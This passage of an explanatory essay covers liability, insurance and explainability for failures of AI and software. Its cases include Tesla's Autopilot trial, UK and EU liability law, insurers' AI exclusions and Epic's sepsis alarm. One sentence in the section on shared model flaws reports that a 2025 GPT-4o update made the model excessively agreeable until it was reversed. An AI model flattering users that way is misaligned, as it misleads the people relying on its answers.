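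On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot on. Autopilot could steer the car within its lane and control its speed, but the driver had to supervise it. McGee dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran a stop sign at more than 60 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet, pushing it into two people. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured. McGee had been pressing the accelerator, which prevented Autopilot from braking.

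The claimants had trouble getting the car's data. Within minutes of the crash, the car sent Tesla a file about it and deleted its own copy. Tesla told the claimants' lawyers that it did not have the file. They hired a specialist who recovered the data from the car's Autopilot computer, and Tesla then found that the file had been on its servers all along. The company admitted handling the matter badly but denied hiding evidence.

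Autopilot had detected the stop sign, the parked car and one of the pedestrians, according to Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc.* This made the case easier to argue than one in which the car had mistaken a pedestrian for something else, as Uber's did in Tempe. The claimants did not have to explain an error in a neural network and could instead ask why Tesla had designed a car that detected these hazards and kept going.

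The plaintiffs said the Model S was defective because it lacked three features. Geofencing would have stopped McGee from using Autopilot on that type of road, a camera could have checked that he was watching the road, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane could have stopped the car. The plaintiffs also argued that Tesla had not given adequate warnings.

These are counterfactual claims, and some of them depend on how McGee would have behaved. If he had been unable to use Autopilot there, he might have left his phone on the floor, or he might have reached for it anyway. Studying Autopilot's network could not show which he would have done, but a jury might reasonably infer it from his testimony and from evidence about how drivers use such systems.

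The Chamber of Commerce argued that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash and that customers did not expect these features. It also warned that automatic braking for hazards outside the lane could cause false alarms and rear-end collisions. It wrote that if courts punish a company for adding one safety feature without others, manufacturers may add none. But General Motors had sold a driver-assistance system with both geofencing and a driver-facing camera since 2017. This shows that Tesla could have included them, though it does not prove that either would have saved Benavides Leon.

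### The damages and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury set compensation at $129 million. It assigned Tesla 33% of the fault and McGee the rest, so Tesla's share was

0.33 × $129 million = $42.57 million

The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, for a total of about $243 million. In February 2026, the judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

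Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia supported the appeal, the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) reported. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce still listed the appeal as pending in August.

Part of the dispute is over how to calculate the limit on punitive damages, which Florida generally sets at three times the compensation. The trial judge tripled the full $129 million, which allows up to $387 million, while Tesla's supporters would triple only the company's share, which allows $127.71 million. A larger question is whether Tesla should pay punitive damages at all. Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. In 2025 a state appeals court rejected punitive damages in another Autopilot case, reasoning that Tesla's system was state of the art and that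 the company had repeatedly warned drivers against misusing it. The relevant evidence here is what Tesla's managers knew and decided, not how the software worked.

Tesla has since settled other cases before they reached a jury. In June 2026 it settled one over a pedestrian killed in Arizona in 2023 (Chen, 2026, *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal pedestrian crash involving Full Self-Driving*). In September it settled another over a car that was on Autopilot when it hit a parked fire truck (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*). The judge in that case had allowed the family suing Tesla to pursue a fraud claim about its marketing, which they could have supported with Elon Musk's public statements.

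### The case for relying on records and inference

Courts often have to decide what caused an injury without direct proof. The best argument for letting them do the same with software is that a stricter rule would reward companies for keeping poor records. Toyota's software did not log the failure that Barr described. If the court had required Bookout to identify the exact bug, she could not have won even if Barr's theory was correct, and Toyota would have benefited from its decision not to log errors.

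Records can also settle important questions quickly. In June 2026, the family of a 76-year-old woman sued Tesla and a driver whose Model 3 had crashed into her home in Katy, Texas (Stan, 2026, *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*). The driver said the car had been on Autopilot. The NTSB then found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode the system (Law360, *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*). This may not decide who is liable, since McGee had also overridden Autopilot and the jury in his case still assigned Tesla a third of the fault. But the parties can now argue about Tesla's design without disputing what the driver did.

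Experts do not always need full access to a system. In 2022 an Australian court fined the hotel-booking company Trivago A$44.7 million for misleading customers about its prices. Route Fifty's *When self-driving cars crash, who's responsible?* describes how the consumer regulator's expert showed, without seeing all of the ranking algorithm, that it did not behave as Trivago claimed. The article adds that this kind of work is likely to be expensive.

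### The case that weak explanations produce wrong verdicts

Toyota's trials are the best evidence for the opposite view. If the software caused some of these crashes, earlier claimants may have lost because nobody had yet presented the defect to a jury. If it did not, Bookout's jury blamed the wrong cause. The verdicts do not contradict each other, because the crashes may have had different causes. But the outcome seems to have depended heavily on what the claimants could afford to investigate and on who survived to testify. Safety Research & Strategies noted in *Toyota Electronics = Guilty In Bookout* that Bookout had survived to describe the crash, while the drivers in two other cases heading for trial had not.

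The investigation also cost far more than most claimants could afford. Barr led a team of seven engineers, spent more than 20 months reviewing the code in a guarded room and wrote an 800-page report. A $3 million award might not justify that work for a single case, but the work made sense because hundreds of other claimants could use the results. Someone injured by a less common product would have no one to share the cost with.

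Claimants also depend on the manufacturer for evidence. In another Florida case, the family of a 19-year-old woman accused Tesla of repeatedly refusing to hand over crash test records, according to Law360's *Tesla Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit*. The claimants in *Benavides* got their data only because they could pay a specialist to look for it.

Better access to records would have helped in both trials, probably more than further knowledge of the mechanism. Barr already had a detailed account of how the Camry's throttle could stick, but he lacked a log showing whether Task X had stopped in Bookout's car. In *Benavides*, the recovered data showed what Autopilot had detected, and the parties then argued about design choices and the driver's distraction.

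A case about a neural network that misread its surroundings could be different. A log would show that the network had labelled a pedestrian as road markings, but the claimant might still have to prove that a reasonable developer could have prevented the error. If the developer had kept the camera images and the exact version of the network, an expert could replay the scene and compare the result with an alternative design's. Interpretability tools might shorten that work or reveal a weakness that the developer should have found, but the claimant would have to pay another expert to use them. The EU has tried to reduce this burden by letting courts presume a defect in some cases.

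## How insurers and new liability laws handle failures nobody has explained

A person hit by a self-driving car in Britain can collect compensation from the insurer without showing what went wrong in the car's software. In the European Union, courts will soon be able to presume that a product was defective when its complexity makes the defect too hard to prove. Under both laws, someone other than the victim bears much of the cost of an unexplained failure and has a reason to investigate it. Many insurers are trying to avoid that cost by excluding AI from their ordinary policies.

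### Who needs the explanation after a British crash

The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer liable when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself on a road in Great Britain. The insurer must pay for deaths, injuries and most damage to property other than the vehicle. As the Act stood in April 2024, it applied only to vehicles on an official list, and only while nobody was controlling the vehicle or needed to monitor it. Tesla's Autopilot would not have qualified in the *Benavides* crash, because the driver had to supervise it.

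The victim still has to show that the car was driving itself and at least partly caused the accident. An explanation based on records is enough for this, but the victim needs access to those records. *Green light for new Automated and Electric Vehicles Act* (2018), a note by the law firm HSF Kramer, pointed out that the Act had no rules on what data a car must store or who may see it. Germany, by contrast, already required automated vehicles to carry a "black box" recording whether the driver or the system was in control.

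In an invented claim, a listed car is driving itself through Leeds when it turns across a cyclist and breaks her hip. Her losses come to £400,000. She was riding without lights, and she and the insurer agree that she was 25% responsible. The insurer owes her

£400,000 × (1 − 0.25) = £300,000

She can receive this money before anyone knows why the car turned. Once a judgment, an arbitration award or an enforceable agreement has settled the amount, the insurer can claim against anyone else who was liable to her, such as the manufacturer. The insurer then has to show that the car was defective or that the manufacturer was careless, which she did not have to do.

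Suppose that the logs alone give the insurer a 30% chance of recovering its £300,000. For £60,000, engineers could replay the scene with small changes and test the software more thoroughly, which would raise the chance to 60%. The investigation would add

(0.60 − 0.30) × £300,000 = £90,000

to the expected recovery, so it is worth the cost. If the cyclist had suffered only a minor injury and received £30,000, the gain would be £9,000 and the insurer would probably leave the failure unexplained. With 20 small claims involving the same model of car, the gain would be £180,000 and the investigation would be worth its cost again.

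The insurer may also want to know whether the owner was at fault. If the owner failed to install an update that they knew, or should have known, was critical to safety, the insurer must still pay the cyclist. It can then recover the money from the owner, as far as the policy allows, if the accident was a "direct result" of the missing update. Engineers could check this by running the updated software on the same scene. If the updated car waits for the cyclist, the insurer has the counterfactual explanation it needs.

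Once a small claim has been paid, the insurer may have no reason to investigate further. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors who would have a reason, because their main purpose is to understand and reduce the risks of automated vehicles. It is "no part of that purpose to establish blame or liability". They can also investigate incidents that could have caused damage but did not. *Driverless cars* (2018), by the law firm Burges Salmon and the insurer AXA, had recommended learning from how Britain regulates and investigates rail, air and sea transport.

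One published version of the 2024 Act marks the section on the inspectors' purpose as "prospective", meaning it had not come into force. According to Shoosmiths' *Beyond the green light*, the government has asked for views on how to set up the new body. The inspectors will not decide who was liable, so an insurer seeking to recover a payout from a manufacturer will still have to build its own case.

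### What European courts may presume

The EU's new product liability directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if it took reasonable care. The directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the original wording, "after 9 December", to include that day.

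Each member state has to put the rules into its own law, and some may be late. Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

As in the United States, a claimant normally has to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them. The directive makes this easier. If the claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court has to protect trade secrets. The court can also require the company to present technical evidence in a form people can understand.

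The directive also tells courts to presume part of the claim in certain situations. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company fails to disclose relevant evidence | The product was defective |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction during ordinary or foreseeable use caused the harm | The product was defective |
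| The product was defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | The defect caused the harm |
| Proof is excessively difficult, especially for technical reasons, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The last rule matters most for AI. The directive's introductory text gives an example of technical complexity in which a claimant could prove a causal link only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. The claimant must still show that a defect or causal link is likely, but does not have to explain how the system's characteristics make proof difficult.

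The cyclist hit by the delivery robot in the earlier example might not need that rule. Driving into a visible person during an ordinary delivery is arguably an obvious malfunction, so she could win without knowing that the network mistook her jacket for road markings. A patient whose tumour an AI system missed would have a harder case, because even a good system misses some tumours. The patient might have to show that the system missed far more tumours than comparable systems do.

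Companies cannot disclose records they never made. The directive partly deals with this, because a product without legally required logging equipment can count as breaking a mandatory safety rule, and is then presumed defective. Toyota's failure to log stopped tasks would have triggered this presumption only if the law had required such a log.

A&O Shearman (2024), a law firm, expected the directive to lead to more lawsuits, particularly over consumer goods, medical products, cars and software. But the directive does not cover money lost by an AI agent, a common type of AI loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that a company selling an agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people but not for these losses, and that JPMorgan leaves its customers to bear its agent's losses.

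### The directive that the EU withdrew

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have let courts presume, in some cases, that a company's breach of a duty of care led to the AI system's harmful output. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused the damage. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

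Members of the European Parliament argued about the withdrawal in October 2026, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Socialist vice-president Alex Agius Saliba called it "a big mistake". Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provided a full set of rules. But the AI Act mainly sets out what companies must do, and fines for breaking it do not compensate the people harmed.

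The Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak wanted a new law to cover the testing and development of AI. The product liability directive does not cover a model that its developer has never put on the market or into service, even if the model harms an outsider during a test. Jahangir (2026) writes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that such incidents had intensified the debate.

### Whether a fair trial requires an explanation

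Before the withdrawal, Grozdanovski (2024), in *The Explanations One Needs for the Explanations One Gives*, criticised both directives because they mainly helped claimants find out whether a company had complied with technical standards. He argued that a fair trial also requires an explanation of how the AI system works and why it produced the harmful decision. Each side must have an equal chance to present its case and challenge the other's evidence, and he thought neither could do so without understanding what caused the harm. In the North American cases he studied, experts wanted to know how a system worked, and litigants wanted to know why it should be considered accurate.

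One can reply that a presumption of defect makes such an explanation unnecessary. The injured cyclist wants compensation, and if the court presumes a defect, she can get it without learning anything about the robot's neural network. Requiring an explanation might even hurt her case, as it could have hurt Bookout's against Toyota.

Two of the cases Grozdanovski discusses, *Loomis* and *Pickett*, are weak evidence against this reply because they were criminal cases. Eric Loomis objected to a risk score that a judge had considered when sentencing him, and Corey Pickett wanted to examine the code of a program that had linked him to DNA evidence. Both men needed to challenge the software's output, and a presumption in favour of an injured claimant would not have helped them.

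Grozdanovski's argument is stronger when the company tries to rebut the presumption. Suppose the robot's maker presents an analysis of the network and blames a rare camera fault caused by vandalism. The cyclist needs access to the system and an expert who can test that analysis. Otherwise, the company may win with an explanation that nobody can check. The company also has a right to a fair trial, and it could lose even though its product was sound if it cannot explain what the product did. That risk is easier to justify, because the company chose to sell the system and is in the best position to keep records and study it. A fair trial over compensation therefore requires that both sides can examine any technical explanation the court relies on, but it does not always require explainable AI.

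### How to price a failure without explaining it

An insurer setting a premium needs to know how often failures will happen, how much they will cost and whether many policies could produce claims at once. The July 2026 proposal *Underwriting the Agent Economy* gives a formula that multiplies the probability of a failure by its cost and by how much the customer uses the system. The formula then adjusts for the system's design, the industry and the risk of simultaneous losses, and adds a profit margin.

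For example, a shop's AI agent handles 200,000 requests a year and makes a serious error once in every 100,000, at an average cost of £20,000. The expected loss is 2 × £20,000 = £40,000. If the insurer adds 20% because the agent can issue refunds on its own and 25% for simultaneous losses, and wants a 20% margin, the premium is

(£40,000 × 1.20 × 1.25) / (1 − 0.20) = £75,000

The insurer can estimate these figures without knowing the mechanism behind a failure. It can estimate frequency by testing the agent on realistic tasks, and severity by using past claims and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the system fail as badly as possible. Past claims alone are a poor guide because the technology changes fast. The length of tasks that agents can complete on their own has been doubling about every four months.

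Insurers have done well at pricing an unfamiliar technology before. Nuclear insurers estimated that a serious reactor incident would happen about once in 400 years of operation, and a later study found this roughly right. A government report from the same period estimated once in 20,000 years. But insurers could send engineers to inspect the plants, and those engineers understood reactors far better than anyone understands a large neural network.

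Tests can miss rare failures, but this matters less to an insurer than to a licensing authority, because the insurer can profit if its estimates are right on average, and it can raise premiums the next year.

### AI exclusions and the policies that replace them

Most insurers did not price AI risk into their existing policies. As of March 2026, over 90% of their exposure to AI agents was in policies that did not mention AI but might still cover its failures. US consumers filed about 800 AI-related lawsuits in 2025, up 140% from 2024.

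Insurers responded by excluding AI. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard US policy wording, introduced optional clauses that remove generative AI from general liability cover. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance filed their own exclusions, and US regulators have approved more than 80% of such forms. The standard exclusion applies to any system that is trained on data and can "create content or responses", so it applies equally to a program that drafts emails and an agent that can move money.

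An exclusion protects the insurer from a risk it doesn't understand, but the business still bears that risk. If the business cannot pay, the people it harms may be unable to collect compensation. A few specialist insurers have begun to sell AI cover, either as an addition to an existing policy or as a separate one. The separate policies cover losses from problems such as false outputs, leaked data and copyright infringement up to $50 million, but the largest companies would need 10 to 100 times as much.

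*Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends tying this cover to audits. An auditor would examine the system and the company's procedures before granting a certificate, repeat the technical tests about every quarter and do a full audit every year. A company that did not fix the problems the auditor found could face a higher premium or lose its cover at renewal, and the insurer might refuse a claim if the certificate had lapsed. AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, already requires quarterly tests with minimum scores. The proposal's lead author works for the company that maintains AIUC-1 and would benefit if insurers adopted this approach.

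These audits check the agent's behavior and the controls around it, such as permissions, filters and logs. A company can pass without being able to explain why its model sometimes invents facts.

### When a claim depends on the cause

The cause matters more once a customer makes a claim. The insurer has to find out what happened, decide whether the policy covers it and see whether anyone else should reimburse the insurer. For instance, a policy may cover mistakes in how the customer set up the underlying model but exclude errors in the model itself, which another company supplies.

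*Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes telling these apart by running the same prompts on the underlying model without the customer's software. Investigators would also check any extra training data, the documents the agent retrieved and the instructions it received. If the model repeats the error without the software, the exclusion probably applies. This counterfactual test depends more on good logs than on interpretability tools.

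Sometimes an insurer has to decide whether many errors count as one loss. Suppose a firm's chatbot gives 500 clients bad tax advice, and each loses £8,000. The firm's policy pays up to £1 million per loss, after the firm has paid the first £10,000. If these count as 500 separate losses, the insurer pays nothing, because each is below £10,000. If they count as one loss of £4 million, it pays the full £1 million.

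Such policies often combine losses from related errors. If the chatbot took all the advice from one false document, this will be visible in the logs. If the model made up the advice, the two sides may argue over whether 500 similar answers came from one flaw inside the network, and interpretability research could in principle settle this. Under the proposal, the contract would avoid this argument by stating what makes errors related, such as a shared faulty dataset. An insurer could also define related errors by something easier to check, such as the model version and the date.

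For major claims, the proposal would have insurers encourage or require a structured report before they settle. The report would cover the system's design, the conditions at the time and the agent's mistakes in observing, reasoning or acting. Investigators might also ask whether managers had ignored warnings from earlier tests. A company may resist producing this report because an injured person could use it as evidence of carelessness. The proposal notes that insurers have sometimes helped customers hide damaging information, and it calls for disclosure rules to prevent this.

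### One flaw in many policies

Insurance works best when one customer's loss doesn't make another's more likely. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance per year of a £1 million loss. It expects to pay £10 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will have no more than 20 claims in about 998 years out of 1,000, so £20 million will nearly always cover a year's claims.

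Now suppose all 1,000 customers use the same model, and there is a 1% chance each year of a flaw that causes every customer the full loss. The expected cost is still £10 million a year, but in one year out of 100 the insurer owes £1 billion. It would have to hold much larger reserves and charge higher premiums to pay for them.

Three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, so this is a realistic concern. In 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively agreeable, and the company reversed it about a week later. A more harmful change could affect thousands of businesses in that time. The danger is somewhat smaller than the market shares suggest, because suppliers offer several models and many developers keep a rival's model as a backup.

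Understanding a shared flaw would help the supplier correct it for every customer at once, but how much this helps the insurer depends on when the flaw is understood. If researchers found and removed enough flaws to halve the chance of a shared failure, the expected cost would fall from £10 million to £5 million, but the worst year would still cost £1 billion. Dividing the customers equally among three models would leave the expected cost at £10 million but reduce the loss from any one model's failure to about £333 million. To do this, the insurer needs only a record of which model each customer uses.

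That protection fails if the three models share a weakness. The same malicious instruction might work on all of them, or their developers might have trained them on the same corrupted data. Testers can try known attacks on each model, but they can't rule out a shared weakness that no test has triggered. The A320's different algorithm protected it from the Flight 72 fault, but an insurer can't be as sure that two neural networks don't share a fault. Interpretability research could help considerably if it could show whether two models fail for the same reason.

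Current audits do little about this problem. AIUC-1 has no controls for the companies that supply the models, where a shared flaw would begin. Even a full explanation of each model might not reveal losses that arise when many agents react to one another, as trading programs have done in stock market crashes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that no more than 50 people worldwide study such failures full-time.

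For now, insurers limit their exposure with exclusions and low payout caps. The proposal predicts that private insurers will offer almost no cover for AI disasters costing more than about $50 billion. It cites US nuclear law as a possible model. Under that law, insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of an accident, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government is responsible for the layer above that.

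## What clinicians needed to know about a sepsis alarm

An insurer can profit from a model that is right on average, but a doctor has to decide about one patient at a time. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* reports that it kills at least 350,000 adults a year in the United States. Early treatment improves survival, but the decision to treat is difficult because the first signs, such as fever and a fast heartbeat, are common in other illnesses.

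Hundreds of US hospitals adopted a sepsis alarm from Epic Systems, the country's leading supplier of electronic health records. Researchers later compared the alarm's scores with what happened to patients at one large hospital and found that it missed most sepsis cases. They found this without examining how the model worked.

### The 2021 test of Epic's alarm

Epic released the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The company had built it from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model used logistic regression, a fairly simple method that multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a risk. It scored each patient from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes, and each hospital chose the score that triggered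 an alert.

A University of Michigan team led by Andrew Wong checked the scores against the hospital's past records. The study covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, as HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) reported. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 cases.

The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, and the Michigan team found 0.63. Tech Brew's *Study* (2021) described this result as the alarm being correct 63% of the time, which makes the alarm sound better than it was. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

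The alarm caught 33% of the sepsis cases and flagged 18% of all patients, according to Patient Safety Solutions. The 12% follows from these figures:

(0.33 × 2,552) / (0.18 × 38,455) ≈ 842 / 6,922 ≈ 0.12

Staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, and they were already treating many of the patients who had it. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or about one for every 38 patients flagged.

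Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, traced the gap to how Epic had defined sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, he explained that the company had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. The model had therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. Singh faulted Epic for using a definition that was not the one that mattered to patients, not for miscalculating.

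### An alarm that followed the doctors

The model's inputs included medication orders, as Epic's director of nursing told Healthcare IT News in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*. If a doctor suspected sepsis and ordered antibiotics, the order could raise the patient's score and set off an alarm for the sepsis she already suspected.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested how much this mattered. It measured the model's performance three times on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, each time leaving out more of the later scores.

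| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before doctors began to act, the model did slightly worse than chance. Early scores are also based on less data, so the treatment orders may not explain the whole decline. But a hospital buys an alarm to find patients its staff have not yet noticed, and this one could not do that at Michigan.

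Kamran and colleagues needed a list of the model's inputs, along with time-stamped records of scores and orders, but not the model's weights. The model was a logistic regression, so Epic's engineers could have read the weight on antibiotic orders directly. Hospitals could not inspect it because Epic kept it proprietary. Even the weights would not have shown how often doctors ordered antibiotics before the alarm sounded, which determined whether the alarm was useful.

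### What hospitals and Epic did next

Michigan had paused the alerts in April 2020, more than a year before Wong's team published its results. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that nurses had complained of too many alerts a few weeks after the hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient. The new disease might have made the model less accurate, or the hospital might have had more very sick patients than its staff could check. The hospital could pause the alerts without knowing which explanation was right. Elsewhere, hospitals turned the alerts off or doctors ignored them, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory*. Operators of the Therac-25 had similarly learned to press a key and carry on when their machine stopped.

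Epic released a second version in November 2022. The company adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis onset and recommended training the model on each hospital's own data, according to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*. The new model combines many small decision trees, which makes it harder to interpret than the old one.

The new version also works better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered 227,091 encounters at four US health systems that had switched to it. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. When the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the new version's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90.

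False alarms remain common. With the alarm set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that began within the next 12 hours. The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital cannot safely copy another hospital's setting. The study did not measure whether the alarm saved lives.

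By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version. More than 100 organisations still used the original, four years after the Michigan study.

Some of them may have had good reasons. In a randomised trial in MetroHealth's emergency department in Cleveland, patients whose care team could see Epic's original alarm spent more days alive and out of hospital. According to Epic, they also got antibiotics almost an hour sooner. MetroHealth sent the alerts to pharmacists as well as doctors, which may have helped. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) found in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* that the same version predicted sepsis poorly in two county emergency departments, but they didn't test its effect on patients. An alarm with mediocre accuracy can still help if staff respond to it quickly and have time to check the false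 alarms. A hospital can find out whether the alarm helps only by trying it with its own staff.

### When clinicians could see what the model relied on

Michigan could judge the alarm from thousands of past cases, but a doctor looking at a single alert has no such record for her patient. An explanation of that alert might help her spot bad advice. Jabbour and colleagues tested this idea in a 2023 randomised study in *JAMA*.

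Researchers gave doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states written cases of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The 457 participants judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Each participant was meant to see two cases without AI and six with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a systematically biased one. The researchers randomly chose 226 participants to also see images showing what the model had relied on, while the other 231 saw only its predictions.

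Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how much the AI's advice changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

| Advice | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations seemed to reduce the harm by about 2.3 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so the true effect could have been zero. Some of the images made the bias plain by highlighting features unrelated to the diagnosis, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Clinicians who noticed this had good reason to ignore the prediction, but clinicians as a group still did much worse than with no AI.

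The study used written cases, and clinicians might be more careful with real patients. It also tested only one common type of explanation. Highlighting part of an X-ray shows where the model found something, but a doctor has to guess what it found there and may assume a plausible medical reason that the model never used.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a smaller experiment with a similar result. In it, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the scan had influenced the prediction. The last gain was not statistically significant. In another experiment in the review, with 118 non-experts, counterfactual explanations increased trust and understanding more than two other kinds of explanation did. Greater trust in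 Jabbour's biased model would have made things worse for the clinicians who saw it.

### London's case for testing over explanation

The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that medicine should care more about whether an AI system is accurate than about whether anyone can explain it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before they understood how it worked, and they are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. Doctors use both drugs because experience and trials have shown that they help.

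Explanations have also misled doctors. For a long time surgeons preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer, on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would stop the cancer from returning. Clinical trials showed that the theory was false. London therefore thinks hospitals put patients at risk for little benefit when they choose a less accurate model because it is simpler. He called a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice". He would limit each system to the task on which researchers have tested it, compare it with ordinary care in trials and keep auditing it once it is in use.

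Epic's alarm mostly supports him. Researchers found its weaknesses by testing it, and its replacement is both more accurate and harder to interpret. But Epic had also tested its first model and reported good results, and it had tested for the wrong thing. Knowing something about how a model works can help researchers choose the right test. Kamran and colleagues knew that treatment orders were among the model's inputs, so they looked at scores from before treatment.

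London discusses a similar case, in which a neural network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. Hospitals usually sent people with asthma straight to intensive care, which lowered their risk. Critics took this as a reason to prefer a model they could read and correct. London replied that the network had correctly predicted who would die under standard care, and that nobody should use it to decide who needs care without testing it for that purpose. He is right, but someone has to notice that predicting who will die under standard care is different from deciding who needs care, and that is easier to notice with a model people can read.

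### The patient unlike those tested

London's comparison with drugs is least convincing for a patient who differs from the people in the trials. Doctors may not know why lithium works, but they know that the kidneys remove it from the body. They can therefore predict that a standard dose could poison someone whose kidneys are failing, even if no trial included such a patient. Doctors can use this partial understanding of the mechanism to judge where the trial results stop applying, but an unexplained score gives them no mechanism to reason from.

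Suppose a woman with an infection is taking steroids, which can suppress a fever. If the alarm relies heavily on temperature, her doctor should not find a low score reassuring. Test results may not settle the matter, because even a large study contains few patients like her. If 1% of 3,000 sepsis patients in a study take steroids and the alarm catches 15 of those 30, the 95% range for the share it catches is roughly

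0.50 ± 1.96 × √(0.50 × 0.50 / 30) ≈ 0.50 ± 0.18

The alarm might catch a third of such patients or two-thirds. The study would include even fewer such patients who also had cancer. This matters in practice because Epic's original model did worse in hospitals with more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

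London accepts that patients often differ from those in trials, and points out that doctors already account for these differences with judgements that nobody else can inspect. But the doctor in this example can work out that steroids might affect the alarm by suppressing a fever only if she knows that the alarm uses temperature and how much it matters.

How much she needs to know also depends on what she has to do when the alarm goes off. Ladkin's exception for programs that predict illness was about preventive treatment. A sepsis alert requires less, since the doctor can examine the patient and order blood tests before starting treatment. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review of this debate, makes a similar distinction. It finds the case against black boxes that act on their own compelling, but not the case against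 all medical AI that lacks an explanation.

Jabbour's results suggest that the people who build and test a model may make better use of an explanation than a busy clinician can. If they learned that an alarm depended on temperature, they could test it on patients taking steroids and, if it failed, tell doctors not to rely on it for those patients.

### When US law exempts decision-support software

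US law gives the clinician's ability to check the advice a formal role. Since the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some decision-support software has been exempt from regulation as a medical device. As the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains, the software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and monitoring equipment.
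- It works with medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or published guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health care professional, not to a patient.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not have to rely primarily on the software.

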